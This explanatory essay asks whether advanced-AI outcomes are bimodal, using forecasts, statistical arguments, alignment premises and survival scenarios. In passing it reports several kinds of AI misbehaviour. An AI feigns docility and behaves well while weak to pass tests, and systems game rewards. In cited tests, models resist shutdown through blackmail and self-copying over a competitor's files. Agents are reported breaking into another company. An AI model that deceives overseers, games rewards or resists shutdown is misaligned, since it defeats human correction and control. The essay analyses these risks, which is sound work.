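# Are the Outcomes of Advanced AI Bimodal, and How Much Planning Exists for Mass Job Loss and Misalignment?

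## What it means for AI outcomes to be bimodal

Many people expect highly capable artificial intelligence to turn out either very well or very badly, with little chance of anything in between. People who debate the future of AI call this expectation bimodal, the statistical term for a probability distribution with two separate peaks. Whether the expectation is right matters for planning, because a government that shares it has less reason to prepare for mixed futures, such as one in which AI stays under human control but still puts millions of people out of work.

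Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave a short version of the claim on Joe Rogan's podcast. According to Sportskeeda, a sports news site, he said AI was "either going to be super awesome or super bad", and put the chance of a good outcome at 80% and the chance of "annihilation" at 20%, which leaves no room for a middle outcome. But his bad outcomes included more than annihilation. He also described an all-powerful, oppressive AI that executes people for misgendering someone.

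A widely shared chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas includes the same pair of futures. In June 2025 Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, plotted American GDP per person from 1870 to 2024 and extended it to 2050 along four lines. One continues the historical growth of about 1.9% a year, and another adds a modest boost from AI. The other two start from a "technological singularity", the moment at which AI overtakes human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything and GDP per person shoots upward; in the other, humanity dies out and it drops to zero. Wynne and Derr mostly expect an outcome between these extremes, and saw "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either singularity. The columnist John Thornhill (Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*)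 gave their central forecast as growth of 2.1% a year for ten years.

### The basic terms

Transformative AI means AI able to do most of the work people now do, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution or larger. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it pursues others. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports how people who work on long-term AI risk judged the danger from misalignment, which the survey described as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their intentions. Misalignment can exist without loss of control, since the system's operators may still be able to switch it off.

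Displacement means losing a job because a machine or program now does the work. It can happen without misalignment, because a system that does exactly what an employer asks can displace the employee. In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model displaced workers as people who must look for jobs in other occupations.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing one. Because the definition includes lost potential, even a future full of healthy and prosperous people can count as an existential catastrophe.

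### Beliefs, crowds and drawings

People call at least three different things bimodal, and they often slide from one to another.

Strictly, the claim that AI outcomes are bimodal is about one person's probabilities. It means that they put most of their probability on very good and very bad futures, and little on those in between. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an earlier survey of AI experts in which some held this view. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The experts as a whole saw a wide variety of good and bad outcomes, but some saw the future as "very binary, extinction or bliss". One commenter said he shared this view. He argued that futures in which an AI keeps a remnant of humanity alive, on a space station for instance, are not stable, because people who are powerless and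 in the way end up dead. The polls' organiser disagreed, replying that humans have killed off close competitors but tolerated many other species that are a small obstacle to them. Their disagreement is about how the world works, and it directly affects how much probability belongs between the extremes.

The spread of p(doom) across many people can't be inferred from the shape of each person's beliefs about outcomes, or vice versa. In that spread, each person supplies a single number, so a peak is a group of people with similar estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, puts it at effectively zero. If half of a group agreed with Yampolskiy and half with LeCun, the spread would have two sharp peaks, even though every member was nearly certain of one outcome.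 If everyone instead gave even odds to extinction and bliss and ruled out the rest, each person's belief would be perfectly bimodal, but the spread would be a single spike at 50%.

The way forecasters are recruited can also produce two peaks in their answers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project whose organisers chose eleven AI sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI because they disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, so the two clusters of answers were built into the design. A wide range of forecasts isn't evidence of two peaks either. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts of what AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade that run from 0.1% to 30%, but the range doesn't show where the forecasts cluster. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom,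 or the Bust, Many Expect* reported that the median forecast for total growth in one expert study was a modest 2.5% a year.

Authors simply choose some other scenarios, such as the singularity lines on the Dallas chart. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that no model or regression lay behind either line, and Wynne and Derr do label both "hypothetical". Authors pick extreme scenarios for good reasons. RAND, an American research organisation, compared a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where it can replace workers completely. Annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average in the Agent World. RAND called the two "stylized boundary scenarios" and assumed that the AI in Agent World was safe and aligned in order to get an upper bound. Jones and colleagues drew three scenarios for 2030, from a modest one in which AI adds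 less than half a percentage point to growth to an extreme one with growth of 15% a year.

Such drawings are not evidence that anyone's probabilities, or the correct ones, have two peaks. An author who believes in a single broad hump and wants to show how far it reaches will draw its two tails, and an author who believes in two peaks will draw the same two lines.

The gaps between the lines in the Dallas chart also depend on the choice of scenarios. Its modest line adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, the low end of a Goldman Sachs range that reaches 3.0 points and has a median of 1.5. If the extra growth passed fully into income per person, the low end would leave Americans about 3% richer in 2050 than under the old trend, the median about 16% and the high end about 34%. Adding lines for the median and the high end would have made the outcomes look much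 less sharply divided. The chart also omits a disappointing future. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank on the chance that AI proves "a damp squib", with negligible productivity gains.

### Five worlds instead of two

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes a fuller set of scenarios. Its format comes from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that correspond to different answers to open problems in the theory of computation. Impagliazzo's worlds are mutually exclusive because each rests on a mathematical conjecture that is either true or false. Aaronson and Barak chose "extreme cases" and assigned them no probabilities. They warn that their worlds are not mutually exclusive and could mix or follow one another.

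Others have estimated the probabilities of Aaronson's five worlds on two public prediction sites. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) asks about 2050, and its figures below come from 230 forecasters in July 2025. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* asks about 2150, and its traders bet play money.

| World | What happens | Forecast for 2050 | Forecast for 2150 |
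|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress stalls, and AI disappoints much as nuclear power did | 11.8% | 10% |
| Futurama | AI remains a tool, with an effect like that of the industrial revolution and good on the whole | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | The technology is similar, but it brings surveillance, mass job loss and a tiny rich elite | 24.7% | 9% |
| Singularia | Self-improving AI treats people as a benevolent god would | 20% | 38% |
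| Paperclipalypse | Self-improving AI wipes people out, from hostility or indifference | 16.5% | 7% |

Musk's two extremes correspond roughly to Singularia and Paperclipalypse. Together they get 36.5% in the 2050 column, which leaves well over half for outcomes he didn't mention. By October 2025, with 245 forecasters on Metaculus, Futurama had risen to 29.9% and Singularia had fallen to 18.3%. These pooled forecasts don't show what any individual forecaster believes, but as a group the forecasters give substantial probability to outcomes between the two extremes.

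The number of peaks in the 2050 column depends on the order of the worlds. Ranking them by how much change AI brings gives one peak in the middle, with 11.8% for the fizzle, 51.8% for the two industrial-scale worlds and 36.5% for the two worlds of self-improving AI. Ranking them from worst to best, with the fizzle between AI-Dystopia and Futurama, gives two peaks with a dip at the fizzle. These peaks are at AI-Dystopia and Futurama, not at the worst and best worlds.

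The ranking from worst to best is open to dispute. Aaronson and Barak note that some people might call a future Futurama while others called the same future AI-Dystopia, much as people now disagree about modern capitalism. A reader of their essay thought it lacked a sixth world, in which AI changes civilisation quickly and brings such a mix of good and bad that people would disagree about whether the result was good overall.

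### When two possibilities make two peaks

A common argument for bimodality is that developers will either solve alignment or fail to, so outcomes must form two clusters. But a mixture of two distributions can have a single peak, so the argument also requires outcomes in the two cases to be far enough apart relative to the spread within each.

Suppose a person scores the future from 0 to 100. If the fork goes well, she expects a score somewhere around a high average; if it goes badly, somewhere around a low one. Let each expectation be a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, with the same standard deviation σ (the usual measure of spread), and let the two branches be equally likely. Her overall belief is then an equal mixture of two bells with averages μ₁ and μ₂, and it has two peaks only if

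|μ₁ − μ₂| > 2σ.

With a standard deviation of 10 points, averages of 42 and 58 give one broad hump, even though she is certain that there is a fork. Averages of 30 and 70 give two peaks. Adult heights also form a single hump. Men and women have different average heights, but the averages are too close together, relative to the spread within each sex, to produce two peaks.

When the two groups of outcomes are not equally likely, their averages must be farther apart for the curve to have two peaks. At Musk's odds of 80 to 20, they must be about three standard deviations apart. A curve with two peaks can still leave a substantial chance of outcomes in between. In the example with averages of 30 and 70, the curve's height at 50 is about 27% of its height at the peaks. With averages of 20 and 80, that figure falls to about 2%, which is closer to what people mean when they say that AI will go one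 way or the other.

A fork between aligned and misaligned AI is not enough to show that outcomes are bimodal. Outcomes must also vary little within each branch compared with the distance between the branches. This is harder to show if aligned AI could lead to either Futurama or AI-Dystopia, because the good branch would then include much worse outcomes.

### A poll with two peaks and perhaps one hump

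The scale used to plot the answers can also create peaks. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that something happens. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2, 99% has 4.6 and 99.9% has 6.9. Equal steps away from 0 on the log-odds scale cover smaller and smaller ranges of probability, so a wide bell curve in log-odds bunches up near both ends when redrawn on a scale from 0 to 100%.

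A bell curve in log-odds centred on even odds has two peaks when redrawn in terms of probability exactly when its variance, σ², exceeds 2. Redrawing the curve means dividing its height by p(1 − p), where p is the probability. Near the centre, at log-odds x, the bell curve falls in proportion to 1 − x²/(2σ²), while the factor 1/(p(1 − p)) grows in proportion to 1 + x²/4. The redrawn curve therefore rises on either side of the centre when 1/4 is larger than 1/(2σ²), which means σ² is larger than 2. At that variance, the range within one standard deviation of the centre runs from about 20% to about 80%.

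In a web poll on whether AI will cause human extinction, answers clustered in the lowest and highest ranges. A forum poster inferred that people estimate the risk by fundamentally different methods, since small disagreements would have produced a normal curve. A commenter replied that the poll contained no evidence of two peaks. In log-odds, the lowest and highest ranges extend to infinity while the two middle ranges are bounded, so a broad distribution with a single peak will always put many answers in the end ranges. The commenter found the results consistent with one normal curve centred on about −2.5, or a p(doom) of 8%, with a standard deviation of about 5.

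Redrawn on an ordinary chart, his curve looks like two opposing camps. About 52% of people have a p(doom) below 10% and about 17% have one above 90%, while fewer than 6% fall between 40% and 60%.

The commenter's argument seems stronger. Independent pieces of evidence multiply odds, so their effects add up in log-odds, and many small disagreements should produce a bell curve on that scale. But four answer ranges are too few to rule out two real camps, and his single hump still implies wide disagreement, since one standard deviation either side of its centre runs from a p(doom) of about 0.06% to one of about 92%. Either way, the poll measures how opinions vary across people, so it cannot show that any of them expects AI to go either very well or very badly.

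### A scale and a date

The number of peaks changes with the scale, so calling outcomes bimodal means little without naming the scale. Three scales come up often, and they give distributions with different shapes.

Survival is the simplest case. Humanity either exists on a given date or does not, so anyone who puts the chance of extinction strictly between 0 and 100% has a forecast with two peaks and nothing between them. The peaks follow from treating survival as a yes-or-no outcome, which leaves out how well the survivors live.

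Income can take any value, but it is a poor measure of human welfare in the futures at issue. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham 2025) summarises a simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. Plotted by output, that future sits near the benign end of the Dallas chart, even though wages collapse. Income is also a poor measure of extinction. If machines kept producing while people died out, output per person would rise, then become undefined once nobody was left. The line that falls to zero on the chart is based on the assumption that production would end when people died out.

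Many philosophers measure outcomes by their moral value, including those who defend Dichotomy, the thesis that the long-term future will almost certainly have either very high value or close to none, whatever we do. People apply this scale so differently that two of them could agree on every event of the next century and still put that future at opposite ends. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, respondents picked the mildest scenario they would still call doom. In one option, an AI takes control without bloodshed and gently prevents people from settling space, while human welfare rises fast. One respondent counted that as doom because of the value lost over the long run. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

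The date matters as much. Outcomes take time to diverge, so a person can consistently hold a single-peaked belief about 2030 and a two-peaked one about 2100. In the two forecasts of the five worlds, the combined share for Singularia and Paperclipalypse rises from 36.5% for 2050 to 45% for 2150. This comparison is weak evidence, because different people made the two forecasts and a play-money bet that pays out in 2150 gives forecasters little reason to be careful.

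Outcomes measured at an early date can look moderate even if the world has already turned toward one extreme. In Aaronson and Barak's Paperclipalypse scenario, AI systems pretend to be docile tools, exactly like those in the Futurama scenario, until they are able to carry out their plan. An observer in those years would record a middling, fairly pleasant world. Musk's remark includes neither a scale nor a date. A checkable version would be more like a claim that there is at least a 90% chance that, by 2100, people will be either extinct or several times better off than today, by a measure of welfare fixed in advance.

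## The argument that powerful AI ends in safety or catastrophe

The best-known argument for bimodality gives a reason to expect the future to fork, and further reasons to expect outcomes on each side of the fork to bunch together. Most of it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. It rests on four premises:

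1. AI will become powerful enough to decide humanity's future.
2. Even small errors in such an AI's goals lead to very bad results.
3. Nobody can undo the first serious failure.
4. If the AI's goals are right, it creates enough abundance to solve most other problems.

The first three premises together produce a peak at the bottom of the scale, and the last one adds a peak at the top.

A sceptical essay, *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value*, describes a shorthand version of the argument that circulates on LessWrong, a web forum where many of these ideas took shape. In this version, an incredibly powerful AI arrives fairly soon. If people have solved alignment and applied the solution by then, the result is close to utopia; otherwise, everyone dies. The only numbers left to debate are p(doom) and the date the AI arrives. The essay calls this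 an extreme simplification that no leading figure necessarily believes.

### Power enough to decide the future

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a minimal case for the first premise. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, is only a matter of time, because nothing in principle prevents it and we have no reason to expect society to block it by default.

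The sceptical essay *What Does AI Want?* repeats Steven Pinker's complaint that the term "superintelligence" is incoherent. Intelligence consists of many abilities, from language to planning, and these may not add up to one quantity that a machine could have more of. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026, first published in *Philosophy of AI* in 2025) relays Bostrom's answer, which is to imagine a mind that has the same thoughts as a person but computes a trillion times faster.

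*Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, avoids the problem by focusing on whether a system is very good at tasks that bring power, such as developing weapons, making money on the stock market or spreading misinformation. Because software is easy to copy, a huge population of capable AIs could also gain power by sheer numbers, even if no single system were exceptional. People may also hand power over because the systems are useful, as an army might with its drones.

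A more common objection is that AI is unlikely to improve in a sudden leap. The argument for such a leap relies on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI as good as its designers at AI research builds a better AI, which then builds a still better one faster. Vinding replies in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that progress also depends on chips and energy. Even with a million times as many programmers, development would soon run short of both, and the whole economy would have to grow before AI could improve much further. He quotes the engineer Ramez Naam, who observed in 2010 that Intel already used its chips to design better chips without setting off runaway growth. But people still did much of the thinking in Intel's design process, so it is weak evidence about AI that improves itself without them.

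The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned the case for gradual change into a general view of AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world a great deal. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. Invention can be fast while adoption stays slow, because firms must reorganise their work and laws must change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control AI much as they control other dangerous machinery, with audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They recommend that governments build society's resilience to unforeseen shocks. On this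 view, most of the probability falls on Futurama and AI-Dystopia, two of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds.

Slow adoption does limit AI that has an effect only when people adopt it. It is less of a limit on a system that acts on its own initiative, or on AI companies that use their own models to do research. Delay may not matter much in the long run either, unless people use the extra time. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, over which a delay of a few decades makes little difference, and they warn of points of no return as people build AI so deeply into the economy that they can no longer remove it.

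The essay against bimodality also predicts that abilities will stay uneven, with AI systems that are superhuman at mathematics and science but not at anything else. Such an AI might design a new material but fail to run a long campaign of deception. Uneven abilities make a takeover by one system harder, though they are less reassuring if many specialised systems work together, or if scientific ability alone is enough to build weapons.

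### Why small errors could be disastrous

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This contradicts the common assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be wise and kind. By intelligence he means skill at finding the best means to an end, which doesn't determine what the end is. A better navigation program finds faster routes, whether its user is driving to a hospital or to a bank he intends to rob.

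The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for this narrow kind of intelligence. According to Bales and colleagues, Müller and Cannon think that only a broader kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals, would threaten humanity, and that an AI with this ability would seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers a strong form of moral realism, on which a superintelligent AI would discover objective moral truths and act on them. This possibility lowers the risk but does not remove it. A risk above zero is enough to justify caution, but a peak at the catastrophic end of the outcome scale requires a considerably higher probability.

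An AI's goal can be dangerous without being hostile, because power is useful for most goals. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or buy more computers, and it would have to stay switched on to keep proving theorems. Similar reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is to cure a disease or run a company, so systems with very different goals may all try to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

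Developers choose how to train a system, but they can't necessarily choose the goals it learns. In reinforcement learning, a system tries a task, receives a reward for how well it does, and changes in ways that earn more reward. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward may fail to capture what the developers want. One system meant to win a boat race in a video game earned reward for points, and learned to steer in circles collecting them. Second, the system may learn a goal that matches the developers' intentions only in training. Another system had to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and learned to pick up shields for protection. It kept collecting shields in places without monsters, where they were a waste of effort.

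In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving children, but it produced people who enjoy sweetness. The difference between what was selected for and what people came to like became obvious only once they had the technology to make sweeteners without calories.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile* argues that a small error in an AI's values can be as bad as a large one, because human values have many parts and losing one can ruin the whole. An AI that shared nearly all of them but lacked our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one excellent experience, repeated forever. The damage comes from how hard the AI pursues its goal. A weak system with a flawed goal does roughly what people want most of the time, while a very powerful one will sacrifice anything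 its goal leaves out for even a small gain.

### Partial alignment and bargaining

Critics have attacked almost every step of this reasoning. According to Bales and colleagues, Peter Salib doubts that AIs would want to improve themselves, since they might not be able to control their successors' goals, and Eric Drexler thinks developers can build advanced AI without goals of its own. Ben Goertzel points out that future systems won't have random goals, because human intentions and training data will constrain them. That last objection seems the strongest, because the danger depends much more on which goals training produces than on how many possible goals are dangerous.

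Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, accepts that AIs and people may have conflicting goals but denies that this conflict must end in destruction. Countries compete for power all the time without wiping each other out, partly because they care at least a little about foreigners. In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics* (2025), Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries also deter one another, which requires roughly comparable strength, and that humanity could not deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself. They add that an AI would have more reason to seek power if people kept replacing it and frustrating its goals. As evidence that alignment is still failing, they cite tests in which one model planned to overwrite a competitor's files with a copy of itself, and in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid shutdown. These tests show that current models sometimes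 behave in misaligned ways, but not that a slightly misaligned superintelligence would leave people with nothing.

Cappelen and colleagues also describe a simple bargaining model. Let p be the probability that a superintelligent AI is aligned. If there is only one, humanity gets everything with probability p and nothing with probability 1 − p. If there are many, a fraction p of them will be aligned. If they all bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones obtain roughly a fraction p of the world's resources, and humanity survives with that share. The average outcome is the same in both cases, but the distribution of outcomes has two peaks at the extremes with a single AI and one peak at p with many AIs that bargain.

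Cappelen and colleagues list several ways the bargain could fail. The AIs may fight, misaligned ones may be able to destroy humanity despite the aligned ones' efforts, or aligned ones may be less capable and so have less to bargain with. The model also depends on some AIs being aligned and others misaligned. If every company uses the same flawed training method, all their systems may be misaligned, and the outcome is again either safety or catastrophe.

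### Only one chance

Engineers usually learn from failures, which doesn't help if the first failure is permanent. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) illustrates the problem with a formula from general risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope.

People can cope fairly well after most accidents, which keeps the risk down. If they lose control of a strong AI, their ability to cope may be zero. The risk formula divides by that ability, so it would then have no finite value, however small the hazard. Engineers often describe reliability in nines, so 99% reliability is two nines and 99.9% is three. Some number of nines is enough for most machines, but a machine whose failure would be permanent must never fail.

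Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which nobody can reach to repair once it has left. Developers can experiment on weak AI systems as often as they like, but those systems couldn't take over even if they tried. Developers learn whether their methods work only when a system is strong enough to succeed, and by then a mistake is fatal. Bostrom adds that a misaligned AI would have reason to behave well while it is weak, so it might pass early tests.

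However, smaller failures would probably come before a fatal one, and people could learn from them. Cappelen and colleagues point to the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and to the nuclear accidents that made reactors much harder to build. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, people could still act to contain them. According to the essay against bimodality, weaker AIs will likely have changed the world fundamentally before any system could permanently disempower humanity, probably in ways that make society more resilient.

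Early warnings can also fail to help. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts development, and years later a more powerful AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

A permanent failure can also be gradual. Vredenburgh distinguishes decisive risks, which happen all at once, from accumulative ones, which build up slowly. No single step in an accumulative process is a disaster, so people may never reach a point where stopping seems justified. Vinding, who expects slow change, agrees that a particular set of values could become locked in gradually. Gradual progress therefore weakens, but does not refute, the premise that people get only one chance.

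### If the goals are right

The premise about abundance gets much less attention than the others. Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* imagines a "solved world", where technology has removed life's practical problems and the hard question is what people should do with themselves. The argument for abundance is that disease, poverty and dirty energy persist largely because labour and scientific talent are scarce. A superintelligent AI with the right goals would supply both at very low cost, and could help people resolve their remaining conflicts.

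Whether the premise is true depends on what counts as the right goals. The developers and users of an aligned AI may want to use it to spy on citizens or keep the profits for themselves. If "right" means only "aligned", the premise is false, because the machines in AI-Dystopia are also obedient. Yudkowsky's standard is far more demanding. He once proposed that an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

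The essay against bimodality argues that alignment may be relatively easy but that humanity probably won't attempt anything very ambitious. It predicts that the future will remain a compromise among many parties, as the present is, and that trade with AIs will be easier than people often suppose. Easy alignment would make the very worst outcomes less likely, and modest aims would do the same for the very best.

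Supporters of the premise can answer that abundance makes compromise easier, because when output is large enough, even a small share of it makes everyone rich. But whoever controls the output has to hand over that share. In the simulation by Korinek and Suh, wages collapsed while the economy boomed. People may also gradually lose the influence they would need to demand a share, even if every machine obeys its owner. Whether abundance solves most problems is therefore partly a political question that technical success at alignment doesn't settle.

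### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues use a shorter argument than the one above. Its two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false.

| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | "Scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful" | Recent progress, talent and money all point the other way |
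| Cultural plateau | "Humanity bans research into AI systems becoming extremely powerful" | The whole world must agree, although each country gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AIs do not destroy humanity because "their goals prevent them from doing so" | AIs and people compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | "we can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of doing so" | Small risks add up over a long period |

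Cappelen and colleagues think a large accident that was clearly AI's fault is one of the more plausible routes to a ban. Two of their critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggest that mass unemployment could have the same effect. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because they know of no good example of unrest over automation leading to a permanent ban. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in England, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law that arose partly from worries about automation. A ban in one country would also leave its rivals free to continue developing AI.

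In this taxonomy, AIs count as aligned even if they don't love or serve people, as long as they have no reason to destroy them. They might care only about abstract mathematics, for example, or want to leave for space. But an AI that left would be useless to the company that built it, so the company would try to build one that stayed.

Oversight must work for a very long time. If the annual risk of destruction were a constant 0.1%, the chance of surviving 2,000 years would be 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. A 90% chance would require an annual risk of about one in 19,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can keep the risk that low, because every safeguard depends on fallible people or fallible equipment. But if safety improves, the total risk can stay small. A risk that starts at 0.1% a year and halves every decade adds up to about 2% over all time. Cappelen and colleagues still expect temporary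 setbacks when AI gains abilities that existing safeguards can't handle. The disagreement is about whether those setbacks become rarer and milder quickly enough.

Cappelen and colleagues define survival broadly. Humanity fails to survive, on their definition, if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. A future in which AI systems take over government but leave people free in their private lives counts as survival. One in which AIs keep humanity in something like a wildlife refuge may involve too little freedom to count fully, they note. Survival therefore includes worlds where AI research stalls, where governments ban it, and where benevolent machines rule, and these worlds differ greatly in how good they are for people.

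Vredenburgh raised the possibility that people survive but their welfare stays low. Cappelen and colleagues think this is less likely than extinction, because an AI that wanted resources enough to push people down to subsistence would probably push them below it. Their reply addresses poverty that AIs impose, but it is less convincing for poverty that arises while people are still in charge, which they concede is possible.

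### How the odds combine

The four stories give a simple way to estimate p(doom). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so

p(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban) × P(no alignment) × P(no oversight),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier routes have already failed. If each route fails half the time, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At a 90% chance of failure each, it is about 66%, and at 10% it is one in ten thousand. Modest disagreements about each route turn into enormous disagreements about the total.

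Cappelen and colleagues conclude that p(doom) is at least 5%. To get it that low, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of success still has to give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance if the plateaus fail. Leonard Dung, another critic, replied that the method yields only an upper limit, since humanity might survive by a route that isn't on the list. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows that one extra route with even odds would halve the 6.25% to about 3.1%, and four such routes would reduce it to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many unlisted routes there are. Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's point in principle but think they have covered most of the plausible routes.

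Correlated failures push the figure the other way. Suppose that there is an even chance that the world is a hard one, where each route fails with probability q, and an even chance that it is an easy one, where each fails with probability 1 − q. Within each kind of world the routes are independent. Every route still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is

½ × (q⁴ + (1 − q)⁴).

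| Chance that a route fails in a hard world | In an easy world | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 70% | 30% | 12.4% |
| 80% | 20% | 20.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 32.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

If each route fails 80% of the time in a hard world and 20% of the time in an easy one, the chance of catastrophe more than triples, although no route is less reliable on average. Each failure is evidence that the world is hard, which raises the probability that the next route will fail too. After three have failed, the fourth fails 79% of the time.

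There are good reasons to expect some correlation between these failures. If AIs turn out to be skilled at hiding their goals, both alignment and oversight become harder. A race between companies or countries makes a ban less likely and leaves less time for safety work. Grossi focuses on the use of AI to supervise other AI, which is unlikely to work if alignment has failed. He assumes that half the chance of successful oversight comes from such methods and removes that half. Oversight then fails 75% of the time, and p(doom) rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. He calls this an increase of about 33%, but it is 50%. When he also removes methods that rely on a ban, he gets 10.4%. The original formula already uses the chance that oversight fails once alignment has failed, so his correction applies only to people who forgot these connections when they chose their numbers.

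Failures can also offset one another. If oversight fails in a small way and causes a frightening accident, a ban becomes more likely. A failed ban, however, could make other safeguards more likely to fail. Grossi suggests that if safety research dried up during an attempted ban and someone built powerful AI anyway, people would have to control it with outdated methods. The figure of about 6%, which assumes that the failures are independent, is therefore a starting point, and how strongly the failures are correlated matters more.

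### Which premises give two peaks

If AI never becomes powerful enough to decide the future, outcomes will depend on the usual mixture of politics, economics and luck, and they could vary widely without forming two clusters. If AI does become that powerful but small errors in its goals do only limited damage, partly aligned systems will produce outcomes between the extremes. If people can recover from serious failures, many futures that begin badly will end somewhere in the middle or better. A cluster of catastrophic outcomes therefore requires the first three premises to be at least roughly true.

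The good peak depends on AI being powerful and its benefits reaching nearly everyone. Without the premise about abundance, the bad outcomes may still cluster while the good branch ranges from a surveillance state to something like utopia. On the 0 to 100 scale used earlier, suppose the bad branch averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5, the good branch averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and the two are equally likely. The combined curve has two peaks, but the upper one is low and broad, so many outcomes are neither utopia nor extinction. The chance of an outcome between 30 and 50 is about one in eight.

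A bimodal forecast also requires both outcomes to have a substantial probability. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will almost certainly die, so their forecast for that case has a single peak. Two sharp peaks make sense for someone who accepts all four premises but is unsure whether developers will get the goals right. Someone who doubts the premises should expect a wide spread of outcomes, with more of the probability in the middle.

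## The argument that the long-term future is near its best or nearly worthless

Dichotomy is the thesis that the long-term future will almost certainly have either very high value or close to none. The case for it comes from moral philosophy and doesn't depend on how powerful AI becomes or what goals it learns. A popular rule about which problems altruists should work on depends on Dichotomy.

### The Maxipok rule

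The rule comes from Bostrom (2003), who noted in *Astronomical Waste* that a civilisation spread through space could support enormous numbers of happy lives, so every year of delay in getting there forgoes a great deal of good. He concluded that utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, should still care far more about arriving safely than about arriving soon. If the settled future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth as much as arriving ten million years sooner.

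The same priority on safety underlies his rule of thumb for people trying to do good impartially, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome (Maxipok). An outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction. A world isn't OK if a misaligned AI keeps a few humans alive, much as we keep giant pandas, or if a totalitarian regime rules forever.

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that Bostrom's reasoning about the size of the future gives us reason to care about any change whose effects last, and that preventing a catastrophe is only one such change. Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He conceded that the concept is less useful if many roughly equally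 plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are.

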